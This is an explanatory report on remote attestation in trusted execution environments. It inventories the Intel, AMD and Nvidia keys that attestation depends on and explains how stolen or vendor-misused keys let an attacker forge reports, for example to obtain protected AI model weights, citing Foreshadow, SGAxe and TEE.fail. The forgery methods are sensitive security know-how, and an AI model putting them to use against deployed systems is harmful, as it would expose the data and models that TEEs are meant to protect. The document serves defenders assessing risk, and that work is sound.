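# When a chip vendor's attestation keys are stolen or misused: how far the damage reaches and how to limit it

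## What an attestation report proves and who stands behind it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from whoever administers the machine. Engineers tend to call an isolated program an enclave and an isolated virtual machine a confidential VM, but here "enclave" means either. Intel offers Software Guard Extensions (SGX) for programs and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for virtual machines. AMD's current version, SEV-SNP, is for virtual machines, and Arm has a design called CCA. Customers use TEEs mainly to run sensitive work on machines they do not control. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a summary of research on attacking TEEs, mentions cryptocurrency transactions, encrypted chats and the training of proprietary AI models as examples.

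A customer can encrypt files on disk and traffic on the network, but a program has to work on plain data, and a cloud provider can normally read the memory of any virtual machine on its servers. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor decrypts data only as it enters the chip, using a key specific to the workload, and encrypts it again on the way back to main memory. The host's software can still start and stop the workload or deny it resources, but if it reads the workload's memory, it gets ciphertext.

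ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists four kinds of attacker in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): another customer on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the hardware, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. TEEs exist chiefly to stop the administrator, though they also make attacks by another customer harder. Chip vendors don't promise protection against the other two. After researchers tapped the memory bus of current servers in 2025, AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it considers physical attacks out of scope. According to ANSSI, the security of a TEE assumes an uncompromised manufacturer, and the agency puts attackers who can coerce a supplier in the same category as the manufacturer.

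ANSSI advises customers not to rely on a TEE against a cloud provider they consider hostile, because researchers have found too many ways around the protection. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that a TEE does not protect against bugs in the customer's own software.

### One attestation from start to finish

Isolation is of little use to a remote customer who cannot tell whether it is switched on. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 servers to run an AI model it has trained. The developer copies the model's encrypted weights to every server and keeps the decryption key on its own machine, the key server. A rented server receives the key only after it presents a valid attestation report, a signed statement of what code an enclave started with and on what platform. (Intel calls such a report a quote.) The developer is the relying party, which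 means it checks the report and decides whether to release the key.

This is a standard use of the technology. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe almost the same case in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards body's reference description of attestation. In their example, a service releases the key to a machine learning model already stored on the customer's device. The developer cannot safely build the key into the software image because the image is unencrypted until it starts, so anyone in control of the host could read the key.

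A server's host software copies the developer's program into protected memory, and the processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte changes. This hash, called the measurement, covers only the initial contents. Code that the program loads later doesn't change the measurement, so the developer has to write the initial program to check everything it loads.

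The enclave then generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and asks the processor for a report. It fills a free field of the report with the public key and a nonce, a random number that the key server has just sent. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The other fields hold the measurement and platform details such as firmware versions.

The machine then signs the report. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, an enclave supplied by Intel does this on a TDX machine, after checking that the report originated on the same host. On an AMD machine, a security processor inside the chip signs the report with a key it derives from the firmware versions and a secret unique to that chip.

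The key server can't trust a signature from an unknown key, so it follows a chain of certificates. According to slides from Intel (2024), a key belonging to the chip certifies the key that signed the report, and Intel certifies the chip's key. AMD's chain likewise runs from the chip's key up to an AMD root key. The developer needs only the vendor's root public key in advance. The rest of the chain arrives with the report or comes from the vendor's servers.

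A genuine chip may still be running firmware with a known security flaw. The report therefore includes the versions of the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the hardware, firmware and microcode that must work correctly for the report to be true. Each component has a security version number, which the vendor raises when it fixes a security flaw. The key server compares these numbers with tables that the vendor publishes and checks the vendor's list of revoked certificates. This data goes stale, so Intel currently sets it to expire 30 days after download.

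The key server checks that the measurement matches the developer's program, the nonce is correct and the versions are recent enough. If so, it encrypts the model key to the public key in the report. Only the enclave on server 412 holds the matching private key, so only that enclave can decrypt the weights. The developer repeats the procedure for the other 999 servers.

### What has to be true for the report to be true

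The developer has not inspected a single chip, so all of this rests on assumptions about the vendor and its hardware. Guttman and Ramsdell, in *Understanding Attestation*, spelled these out for an older version of Intel's SGX, in which an Intel server checked the signatures. They fed the protocol to a program that works out everything that must have happened if a given exchange succeeds, and found that it needed three rules to reach the conclusion a customer wants:

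- If a processor's internal secret is safe and the processor vouches for an enclave, then an enclave with that code and that public key exists on it.
- If Intel's server accepts a signature, then the signing key was made with Intel's participation and nobody has stolen or misused it.
- A key of that kind exists only on a genuine processor whose internal secret is also safe.

Guttman and Ramsdell offer no evidence that the rules hold. They note that a published attack had already shown that the rule about the signing key did not hold, so SGX at the time did not satisfy their assumptions.

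The more recent *Annex C Threat Model* (MITRE, 2026), a draft for organisations that want to attest their cloud workloads continuously, openly makes the same assumption that nobody has compromised the keys that sign reports and microcode. It concedes that the framework cannot detect forged measurements if the root of trust in the silicon fails.

An ordinary report also omits the machine's owner and location. An attacker can therefore pass off a machine they control as one in a guarded data centre (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). A practitioner's essay, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, describes how its author can boot Google's published firmware in a basement lab and get a TDX report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

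### Three ways to forge a report

A forged report passes verification even though its description of the enclave is false. The damage it causes depends on whose key was used to sign it.

To steal one chip's key, a thief needs access to the processor and a way to extract the key. The thief then has a real certificate for a real chip. Because the certificate ties the key to that chip's identity, the vendor can revoke it if it learns of the theft.

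A vendor holds private signing keys for certifying chips and for signing firmware. Someone who steals a key that certifies chips can forge attestation reports without having a chip. They can generate a signing key, issue a certificate for it under any chip identity, and sign whatever reports they want.

The vendor could also misuse its own keys, willingly or under compulsion. There would then be no theft to discover, and the organisation that would normally publish the revocation would be the one responsible for the forgery. It may not even need a new certificate. Sakurai writes that the vendor knows either a chip's signing key or the secret from which it derives. If so, the vendor could sign as an existing chip. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether vendors keep such secrets for every chip. The basement-lab author thinks that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" do, but labels the idea of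 a government demanding them as speculation.

Some customers rely on a verification service run by the cloud provider or chip vendor instead of checking reports themselves. Such a service could approve bad evidence without anyone forging a chip's signature, which is why MITRE lists a coerced verification service among its threats.

### How one failure spreads to a whole fleet

People use "fleet-wide" for two quite different situations, and the remedies differ as well.

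Many chips can share the same weakness. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, an administrator with full control of the host can extract the chip's root secret using software alone. The administrator can then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions newer than the one the chip is running. Each Milan chip has its own secret, so the attacker has to repeat the work for each one. But a TEE is supposed to protect against the administrator, and a report from a Milan chip no longer shows the relying party whether its administrator has extracted the secret.

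In the other case, the hardware may be sound nearly everywhere, and the problem is the relying party's acceptance rule. The developer in the example has 1,000 particular servers in mind, but the key server accepts a report from any genuine, up-to-date chip. An attacker with the key from just one such chip can therefore pose as server 412, or as a server that does not exist, and claim to be running any enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this attack in *TEE.fail*. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted a key from one fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports. The chip does not have to belong to the victim or the victim's cloud provider. Robert Buhren and colleagues had already made this point about AMD's processors in *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), where the attacker buys a chip solely to extract its key.

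Revocation works much better against a single stolen key than against a weakness shared by many chips. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake reports with one genuine key, and Intel stopped it in November 2025 by updating its revocation lists. Relying parties with an old copy of the list would have kept accepting the fakes. Revoking one or two Milan chips achieves nothing, because the others have the same flaw.

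The relying party can also narrow its rule. Birkholz and colleagues caution against treating all of a manufacturer's devices alike when only some should have access, and describe verifiers that trust specific devices. If the developer listed its 1,000 chips, a key from any other chip would fail the check. The list would not stop someone with the vendor's certifying key, who could put a listed identity into a new certificate.

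A failure's reach is the number of chips whose reports it has made unreliable, which is a separate question from which chips the relying party accepts. Reach has four levels.

| Reach | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Someone has the chip's own signing key or root secret | The key behind the TEE.fail bot |
| A group of chips | Several chips depend on a common secret, or their signatures cannot be told apart | AMD's seed for one cloud provider; Intel's older group signatures |
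| A processor generation | A design flaw exposes the secrets of every chip of that type | EPYC Milan |
| Every chip of the vendor | Someone steals or misuses a key on which the whole certificate chain depends | A forged certificate under the vendor's root |

At the group step, Sakurai explains, AMD lets a cloud provider sign reports with a key derived from a seed that AMD holds for that provider, so a leaked seed would affect that provider's machines but not its competitors'. Intel's older scheme formed groups differently. In *SoK*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain that a chip signed as an anonymous member of a group, and the relying party learned only that some genuine chip in the group had signed. Suspicion about one member could therefore spread to the rest.

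Even the smallest failure, the theft of a single key, is enough for an attacker to obtain the developer's model weights if the rule for releasing them accepts any genuine chip.

### What a forged report gives an attacker

With a forged report, the attacker gets whatever the relying party sends to enclaves it trusts. In the example, the attacker writes an ordinary, unprotected program, generates a key pair, and signs a report containing the developer's expected measurement, the attacker's own public key, and the fresh nonce from the key server. The report passes every check, so the key server sends the model key encrypted to the attacker, who uses it to decrypt the weights. The attacker still has to reach the key server and obtain the encrypted weights, which is easy for someone at the cloud provider and harder for an outsider.

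This has worked on more than the researchers' own demonstration programs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers behind a related attack called WireTap used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the seed from which the network derives its decryption keys. A fake enclave can also deceive people about where their work is running. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection, partly by presenting evidence from a different computer as their own.

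A forged report does not let an attacker read the memory of an enclave already running elsewhere. The key that signs reports is separate from the keys that encrypt memory, and in confidential VMs the hardware uses a different temporary memory key for each VM. If users have sent private prompts to server 412, an attacker cannot read them with a key from another chip. The attacker would need a way into server 412 itself. To read later prompts, the attacker could instead trick users into sending them to a fake server.

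This limit protects the developer's weights much less, because all 1,000 servers hold the same model. An attacker who has fooled the key server once has no reason to break into any of them.

Systems that move running enclaves between machines are also an exception. In the earlier versions of AMD's technology that Buhren and colleagues attacked, an attacker with a forged report could pose as a valid destination for a virtual machine's migration and receive its data without ever touching the server it had been running on.

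## Listing the keys that an Intel, AMD or Nvidia report depends on

Each attestation report depends on a dozen or so secrets. Some are stored in the chip, some in the vendor's data centre, and a few in both. Before judging how much damage a theft could do, a relying party should list these secrets and note where each is stored, who else may have a copy, what it signs and how many chips depend on it.

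### Intel's two fused secrets

Intel burns two secret keys into the fuses of every processor that supports SGX. Fuses are microscopic links that the factory can blow once to store data permanently. The root provisioning key lets Intel recognise the chip as genuine. The root sealing key protects data that enclaves save to disk, so only the same chip can read it back. Both keys differ from chip to chip.

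Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2021), by Johnson, Makaram and other Intel employees, explains that the company uses the copy to calculate the chip's signing key and issue a certificate for it, without the chip having to send anything. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older Intel documents described the copies as stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, inside a protected data centre. Intel no longer publishes documentation on this key, so customers can't look up whether the copies are still stored this way.

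The root sealing key is supposed to exist only in the chip. Intel states that it generates the key at random, burns it into the fuses and then removes all traces of it from its systems. Swami (2017) had argued in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* that customers should assume Intel knows the key unless the chip itself creates it. Intel's statement suggests that the factory creates the key and injects it, because otherwise there would be no traces to remove. Intel may well delete the key as promised, but customers cannot confirm that it does.

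Lauverjat's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* describes another key, the 128-bit Global Wrapping Key, which is built into the processor's circuitry and encrypts the two fused secrets. Intel has not officially documented it, and researchers inferred the design from Intel's patents. All chips that Intel makes from the same mask, the stencil for printing the circuit, share this key. It signs nothing, and a thief who had it would still need the encrypted secrets from a particular chip. On some discontinued low-end processors, however, a researcher has already read out the encrypted secrets, so only the wrapping key still protects them.

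### How Intel's chain reaches the report

Neither root key signs a report directly. The processor derives Intel's per-chip signing key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from the root provisioning key and the processor's version numbers. Intel defines the PCK as unique to the processor or server, its hardware TCB and the version of the enclave that uses the key. A security update therefore gives the chip a new PCK, which needs a new certificate.

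Heise online says the PCK is derived from both root keys, but Johnson and colleagues, who are Intel engineers, mention only the root provisioning key. Their version makes more sense, because Intel could not calculate the PCK if it depended on a secret that Intel had erased.

Only enclaves signed by Intel can use the PCK. One of them, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses it to sign a statement that Intel's quoting enclave created a particular attestation key on genuine hardware. The quoting enclave signs the reports that relying parties receive. TDX works the same way, and in its setup guide, Intel tells operators of TDX machines to keep each machine's PCK certificate available.

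The quoting enclave's key derives from a sealing key, which in turn derives from the root sealing key, as Intel's support staff explained to a customer. If Intel really erases the root sealing key, it does not know the key that signs server 412's reports. This gives the developer only limited protection, because Intel can calculate the PCK and use it to certify a different attestation key.

The inventory should also include the keys Intel uses to sign its own software. Swami writes that in the early version of SGX, another Intel enclave decides which enclaves may use keys derived from the root provisioning key, and it approves only those Intel has signed. Intel's enclave-signing key therefore controls access to the PCK on every chip. Its microcode-signing key is just as important, because microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, handles the secrets that the other keys are derived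 from.

### Servers with more than one processor

Many cloud servers have two processors. The operating system may move an enclave from one to the other, so both have to produce the same keys. Intel did not want either processor to reveal its fused secrets to the other. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors instead generate a shared set of random platform keys when the server is first set up. Each processor encrypts a copy with its own hardware key, and the server stores the encrypted copies in flash memory.

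Intel can't calculate keys that a server chose at random in someone else's data centre, so the server has to send them. Intel's *SGX Multi-Package Attestation Components* sets out the steps:

1. The microcode writes a file, the platform manifest, that describes the processors and contains the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them.
2. Each processor signs the manifest with another per-chip key, the Provisioning Registration Key.
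3. The registration service checks these signatures against its database of certificates for genuine chips.
4. It then calculates the server's PCK and issues a certificate. Until this happens, the server can run enclaves but cannot prove it to a remote party.

How the owner registers a server determines what Intel keeps afterwards. With direct registration, Intel stores the encrypted platform keys and can issue later certificates without seeing the manifest again. With indirect registration, Intel says it uses the keys only long enough to issue the certificate and keeps only descriptive data about the server, so the owner has to store the manifest and send it again for every new certificate.

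The PCK certificate records the choice in a field named "Cached Keys". The developer can read server 412's certificate to see whether Intel stores that server's platform keys. If the field is false, the developer still has to trust that Intel doesn't store them, because the registration service handles the keys in both cases. The owner can't change the setting later without resetting the server and generating new platform keys.

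The registration service has two important keys. Its decryption key can decrypt the platform keys in every manifest encrypted for the service. Its authorisation key signs the certificates that allow a newly installed processor to receive a server's existing platform keys.

### Intel's certificates and version tables

Intel (2020) specifies a single root certificate, valid until the end of 2049. It certifies two intermediate authorities. One issues PCK certificates for single-processor machines, and the other issues them for machines with several processors. The intermediates' certificates last about 15 years, and a PCK certificate lasts about seven. The root and both intermediates each publish a revocation list.

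The root also certifies the key that signs Intel's version tables. This key's certificate doesn't allow its holder to issue further certificates, so a thief could not use it to certify a fake chip, but could publish a table that lists vulnerable versions as current. The same key signs the tables for all of Intel's platforms.

A PCK certificate contains an identifier for the processor or server, its model, and 17 version numbers, of which 16 are for individual components of the TCB and one is for the Provisioning Certification Enclave. The developer can use the identifier to approve 1,000 particular servers.

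### Why the older group signatures are gone

Intel's older attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), used group signatures that hid the chip's identity. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), Intel built its attestation service around EPID to protect users' privacy. SGX first appeared on desktop and laptop processors, whose owners might not want every online service to receive a permanent identifier for their machine.

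Every chip in an EPID group has its own private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. To join, a chip first uses a key derived from its root provisioning key to prove to Intel that it is genuine. It then obtains its private key through a protocol designed to hide that key from Intel. Swami explains that the chip then uploads a backup of the private key to Intel, encrypted with a key that depends on both fused secrets. Intel can read the backup if it has a copy of the root sealing key. Outsiders can't check whether it does, so Swami advised assuming that Intel knew every chip's EPID key.

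Today's scheme uses ECDSA, a standard digital signature, with a separate PCK certificate for each processor or server. The certificate identifies a single machine, which a group signature does not, so the developer can recognise server 412 and Intel can revoke that machine alone. The developer can also run the whole check itself, whereas EPID relied on Intel's attestation service.

Data-centre customers wanted that independence, which Intel gives as the main reason for leaving EPID out of its 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors (codenamed Ice Lake) and all later ones in that line. Consumer chips and the smaller Xeon E processors did support EPID. Intel shut down the EPID attestation service, including all versions of its API, on April 2, 2025, and now lists ECDSA as the only type of attestation that SGX supports. The inventory for a current deployment therefore needs no EPID keys, but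 the developer should check that none of its software still calls the old service.

### AMD's root keys and the old static key

AMD's chain is shorter because it has no quoting enclave, and AMD directly certifies the key that the chip's security processor uses to sign reports. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines the certificates. The AMD Root Key, at the top of the chain, certifies an intermediate key called the AMD SEV Key, which signs the certificates for individual chips. The root and intermediate certificates are valid for 25 years.

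AMD uses a separate root key for each of the server generations Milan, Genoa and Turin, though Siena, a relative of Genoa, shares Genoa's. The loss of Milan's root key would therefore leave Turin's certificates intact. Intel, by contrast, has a single root for all its SGX and TDX machines.

Robert Buhren and colleagues analysed AMD's firmware for *One Glitch to Rule Them All* and found that the security processor also used the AMD Root Key to check its own firmware at start-up. On Milan, AMD gave the firmware that handles SEV a separate signing key, but the operating system underneath it still depended on the root key. A list of AMD's keys should therefore include those that sign firmware as well as those that sign certificates.

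The first versions of SEV signed with a static Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which each chip derives from a fused secret. Firmware updates didn't change the CEK and AMD had no way to revoke it, so a leaked CEK remained useful indefinitely. Newer chips still have a CEK. Shen and Qin explain that these chips need it to run older types of virtual machine, and that on Milan the chip's public identifier also comes from it. On Turin, AMD replaced the 64-byte identifier used on Milan, Genoa and Siena with a random 8-byte serial number.

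### How the VCEK changes with the firmware version

For SEV-SNP reports, AMD replaced the static key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), so that a chip signs with a different key after a security update. The old firmware must not be able to work out the new key, or an attacker who broke the old firmware could pretend to have installed the update. But the new firmware must be able to produce the old key, because AMD lets server operators report an older version for compatibility.

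AMD gets both properties from a chain of hashes. A good hash function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The chip uses a root secret as the seed for the highest possible version, and hashes it once for each step down to a lower version.

Suppose that versions run only from 0 to 7, and that the "hash" of a number is the last three digits of its square. If the root secret is 237, the seeds are as follows:

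| Version | Seed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 237 | The root secret |
| 6 | 169 | 237² = 56,169 |
| 5 | 561 | 169² = 28,561 |
| 4 | 721 | 561² = 314,721 |
| 3 | 841 | 721² = 519,841 |

Firmware at version 4 has the seed 721. It can square this number and keep the last three digits to get 841, the seed for version 3. To get the seed for version 5, it would have to find which number gave 721, and eight different numbers below 1,000 do. An attacker could try every number in this small example, but AMD uses SHA-384, a standard hash function with 384-bit outputs, which makes that infeasible. However, anyone who has the root secret, 237, can calculate every seed in the table.

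The real chain has versions from 0 to 255. If the first component, the boot loader, is at version 4, the chip hashes the root secret 251 times. Code in the chip's permanent memory does this before any updatable firmware runs, and it is supposed to be the only code that has access to the root secret.

The key derivation covers several components, including the SEV firmware and the microcode. After finishing one component, the chip adds eight zero bytes to the front of the result and hashes it again to start a new chain for the next. A standard procedure then turns the final value into the VCEK, an elliptic-curve signing key. At each stage, the firmware also receives the seed for the version just below its own, from which it can calculate keys for older versions.

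With this arrangement, once a chip has gone down one version on an early component, it can start the later chains from the top. For example, firmware with boot loader version 4 and microcode version 200 can calculate a valid key for boot loader 3 and microcode 255. Buhren and colleagues don't consider this a vulnerability, because the boot loader has more privileges than the microcode and the key shows that the boot loader is old. But the developer's key server still has to compare every version number with its own minimum. If it checked only the microcode, it would accept an impossible version from an outdated machine.

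### What AMD must be keeping

AMD's specification does not state whether the company keeps a copy of each chip's root secret, but it is hard to see how AMD's certificate service could work as it does without one.

To get a VCEK certificate, a customer sends AMD the chip's identifier and a set of version numbers. The chip itself contributes nothing. AMD creates the certificate on the spot and does not store it. Customers can even fetch certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so that they are ready when the update arrives. (Elsewhere the specification lists an error for version numbers above the latest one, but the service must at least cover updates that came out after the chip left the factory.)

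To write this certificate, AMD needs the chip's public key for the requested version. Hashing a seed gives only the seeds for lower versions, so AMD has to start from a seed for that version or a higher one. AMD could in theory have calculated every public key at the factory, but each Milan or Genoa chip has more than 500 million permitted combinations of version numbers. It is far more likely that AMD keeps the root secret, or something equivalent, in the hardware security modules that run its certificate service.

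Every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. Standard revocation lists identify a certificate by its issuer and serial number, so AMD's list cannot ordinarily single out one chip. A developer who wants to reject a particular AMD chip should be ready to block its identifier directly.

### The key that a cloud provider's machines share

AMD derives a signing key called the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) from a cloud provider's seed. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the seed is 256 bits long, and each provider has a separate seed for each processor generation. A hash chain like the VCEK's turns the seed into keys for different firmware versions.

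The provider obtains the VLEK from AMD and loads it into the security processor with a special command, according to a Linux patch reviewed by AMD's Lendacky. The key does not come from the chip's fuses. Once it is loaded, the virtual machine can ask for a report signed with either the VCEK or the VLEK. Shen and Qin write that the VCEK protects the VLEK on its way into the chip, so the VLEK's security depends on the security of the chips that receive it.

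A VLEK certificate contains the provider's name where a VCEK certificate has the chip's identifier. This is convenient if the developer only wants to know that its servers belong to a certain cloud provider. If it wants to accept only 1,000 specific machines, it needs VCEK signatures, because a VLEK certificate doesn't distinguish between the provider's machines of the same generation. VLEK and VCEK certificates have separate intermediate certificates, but both lead to the same AMD Root Key.

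### Nvidia's keys and the second report

A server for large AI models does most of its computation on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's report does not cover. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, therefore produce their own reports. Each GPU has a private identity key in its fuses, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it creates a separate attestation key for the firmware it has loaded and certifies that key with the identity key. It then signs its reports with the attestation key. These certificates chain up to an Nvidia root certificate through several intermediates.

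Customers can't tell from these certificates whether Nvidia keeps a copy of the identity key. There is no equivalent of Intel's "Cached Keys" field.

The GPU's report contains measurements of its firmware and settings, which the relying party compares with reference measurements. These are the values Nvidia expects for each version of the driver and firmware, and the relying party downloads them in signed files. Someone with the key that signs these files could make altered firmware look legitimate, even though they could not forge the GPU's signature. The relying party also checks with Nvidia's online revocation service that the certificates are still valid. The developer has to decide whether the relying party's software refuses the GPU or skips this check when the service is unreachable.

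Nvidia's remote attestation service can do the whole check of the report for the customer and return a signed verdict. This saves the developer work, but the key that signs the verdicts then belongs on the list too.

The developer has to connect the GPU's report with the CPU's. This usually happens inside the confidential virtual machine:

1. The Nvidia driver in the virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the GPU.
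2. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and receives a signed report.
3. It either checks the report itself or passes it to the key server.
4. It requests a report from the CPU, whose measurement shows what software handled the GPU's report.

If the key server checks both reports, the virtual machine should hash the GPU's report together with its own public key and the key server's nonce, then put the hash into the free field of the CPU's report. Hashing all three together makes them fit in AMD's free field, which is only 64 bytes long. The key server can then calculate the same hash and check that the reports belong to one request.

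The GPU's signature does not prove which computer the GPU is in. The developer relies on the software in the virtual machine to report the GPU it is actually using, and only the CPU's report shows that this is the right software. An attacker with a stolen CPU key can therefore pass along a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else, as TEE.fail demonstrated. A stolen GPU key is less useful on its own, because the attacker would also need control of a host to present their own device as a protected GPU. But if the virtual machine accepted the device, it would send the decrypted model weights to it.

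### The developer's inventory

The developer needs only the rows for hardware that its key server accepts. If the server accepts either Intel or AMD machines, the developer needs both sets of rows, and a report forged with either vendor's keys is enough to obtain the weights. Accepting a second CPU vendor as an alternative therefore adds to the list of dangerous keys. Also requiring a valid Nvidia report adds a check, but that check still depends on the CPU's report.

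| Key | Where it is held | Who else knows it | What it signs or protects | Chips that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Processor fuses; encrypted flash memory on multi-processor servers | Intel keeps a copy; for multi-processor servers, this depends on registration | Signs nothing itself; the PCK derives from it | One processor or server |
| Intel root sealing key | Processor fuses | Nobody, according to Intel | Signs nothing itself; protects stored data and the quoting enclave's key | One processor |
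| Intel Global Wrapping Key | Processor circuitry | Presumably Intel | Encrypts the fused secrets | All chips from the same mask |
| Intel PCK | The processor derives it | Intel can calculate it | The quoting enclave's key | One processor or server, at one version |
| Quoting enclave's key | Intel's quoting enclave | Nobody, if Intel erases the root sealing key | Attestation reports | One processor or server |
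| Intel enclave- and microcode-signing keys | Intel | Nobody outside Intel should | Intel's enclaves and microcode | All chips that accept the signed code |
| Intel registration service keys | Intel | Nobody outside Intel should | Protect platform keys and approve added processors | All multi-processor servers that use the service |
| Intel root and intermediate keys | Intel | Nobody outside Intel should | Certificates and revocation lists | All SGX and TDX machines under the root; fewer for an intermediate |
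| Intel version-table key | Intel | Nobody outside Intel should | Tables of current and outdated versions | All SGX and TDX machines |
| AMD CEK | The chip derives it from a fused secret | AMD has not made this clear | Reports for older types of virtual machine | One chip |
| AMD VCEK root secret | Chip fuses | Very probably AMD | Signs nothing itself; every VCEK derives from it | One chip, at all versions |
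| AMD VCEK | The chip derives it | AMD can very probably calculate it | Attestation reports | One chip, at one set of versions |
| AMD VLEK seed | AMD | Nobody outside AMD should; chips receive keys derived from it | Signs nothing itself; the VLEKs that sign reports derive from it | One provider's machines of one generation |
| AMD root and intermediate keys | AMD | Nobody outside AMD should | Certificates; the root also signs some firmware | One processor generation, or two for Genoa and Siena |
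| Nvidia GPU identity key | GPU fuses | Customers cannot tell | The GPU's attestation key | One GPU |
| Nvidia root and intermediate keys | Nvidia | Nobody outside Nvidia should | GPU certificates | All GPUs under that certificate |
| Nvidia reference-measurement key | Nvidia | Nobody outside Nvidia should | Expected firmware and driver values | All GPUs that the files cover |
| Nvidia verdict-signing key | Nvidia | Nobody outside Nvidia should | Results from its attestation service | All GPUs that the developer checks through the service |

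## Judging how far a stolen Intel key reaches

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted keys that sign or certify Intel's attestation reports. At first they needed only software, but more recently they have attached cheap electronics to a server's memory. Each theft started with a single chip, not with Intel itself. How far the damage spread depended on what that chip had in common with others and which chips relying parties would accept.

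### Foreshadow and Intel's own enclaves

Processors save time by working ahead, a technique called speculative execution that has caused a long series of security flaws. A processor may start calculating with data before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the calculation leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip. An attacker can detect these traces by timing later memory accesses.

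*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used one of these flaws against SGX. The processor decrypts an enclave's data inside the chip, so the cache contains it unencrypted. On the affected chips, an attacker who controlled the operating system could make the processor calculate briefly with this data before the check stopped it. By repeating this, the researchers could read an enclave's entire memory.

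Careful programming could not protect an enclave from Foreshadow. Similar attacks at the time relied on vulnerable patterns in the enclave's code, which its author could remove, but Foreshadow needed none and worked even when the enclave wasn't running. It therefore worked on Intel's own enclaves too, including the quoting enclave that signs reports. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted that enclave's attestation key and used it to sign counterfeit reports. A remote party accepted them as proof of a genuine enclave, although the code was running outside SGX and under the researchers' full control.

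Foreshadow required control of the machine's software, but no physical access or special equipment. SGX is designed to protect against an attacker with that control. The attack was also unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs, so nobody could tell how many keys had already been stolen. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected every SGX-capable Core processor of the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations, but not its Atom family. On the four-step scale, Foreshadow therefore reached whole processor generations.

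Two teams had independently found the flaw and reported it to Intel in January 2018, seven months before publication. Intel then found two related flaws that could expose data from the operating system or other virtual machines. Intel released microcode updates, and makers of operating systems and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) also had to change their products.

### Why one EPID key mattered to millions of chips

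The keys that Foreshadow exposed belonged to EPID, Intel's older group-signature scheme, in which a group could contain millions of chips.

Suppose a thief has the key of one machine in a group of a million. A relying party cannot tell the thief's signatures from those of the 999,999 honest machines, so it can either accept all the group's signatures, including the thief's, or reject them all. Van Bulck and colleagues concluded that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in the whole SGX ecosystem.

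EPID had two ways of blocking individual members of a group. Anyone with a leaked private key could test whether a signature came from it, so Intel could put the key on a list and relying parties could refuse its signatures. If Intel didn't have the key, it could list a signature the thief had made, and every chip in the group then had to prove, without identifying itself, that it hadn't made that signature. Both methods required Intel to obtain either the key or a signature it knew was the thief's, so neither helped much against a thief who kept the key secret and used it sparingly.

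Each of today's PCK certificates identifies a single machine. This limits the reach of a stolen key to one chip instead of a group, but it doesn't make the key harder to steal.

### SGAxe takes the same kind of key again

Two years after Foreshadow, Stephan van Schaik, Andrew Kwong, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom used a different attack to extract EPID attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave (*SGAxe*, 2020). They built on their earlier attack, CacheOut, which recovered data as the processor moved it out of the cache. With the keys, they could pass off fake enclaves as genuine.

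Again, the attacker needed to control only the host's software. The target machine had Intel's latest updates, including those for Foreshadow. SGAxe affected several related processor generations that shared the flaw, and Intel released another round of microcode updates in response.

Such updates protect a relying party only if it requires them. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, relied on SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website that accompanies van Schaik and colleagues' survey of SGX attacks, PowerDVD accepted machines without current updates because requiring home users to update their firmware was impractical. Most published SGX flaws therefore still worked against it. The researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated machine and extracted the machine's attestation keys.

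The developer in the running example can be stricter than CyberLink, because a cloud provider can update its servers. For flaws like Foreshadow and SGAxe, rejecting outdated machines works reasonably well once the update is out. Until then, the relying party cannot recognise the affected reports.

### Why repeated data gave the key away

The attacks of 2025 exploited the way server processors encrypt memory, which no update can change.

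SGX on desktop and laptop chips mixed into the encryption a value that changed with every write, so the same data looked different each time it reached memory. This took extra work and limited how much memory SGX could protect. For servers, Intel wanted to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, so it chose a simpler method that mixes in only the memory address. As Sakurai explains, identical data at the same address then produces identical ciphertext as long as the encryption key stays the same.

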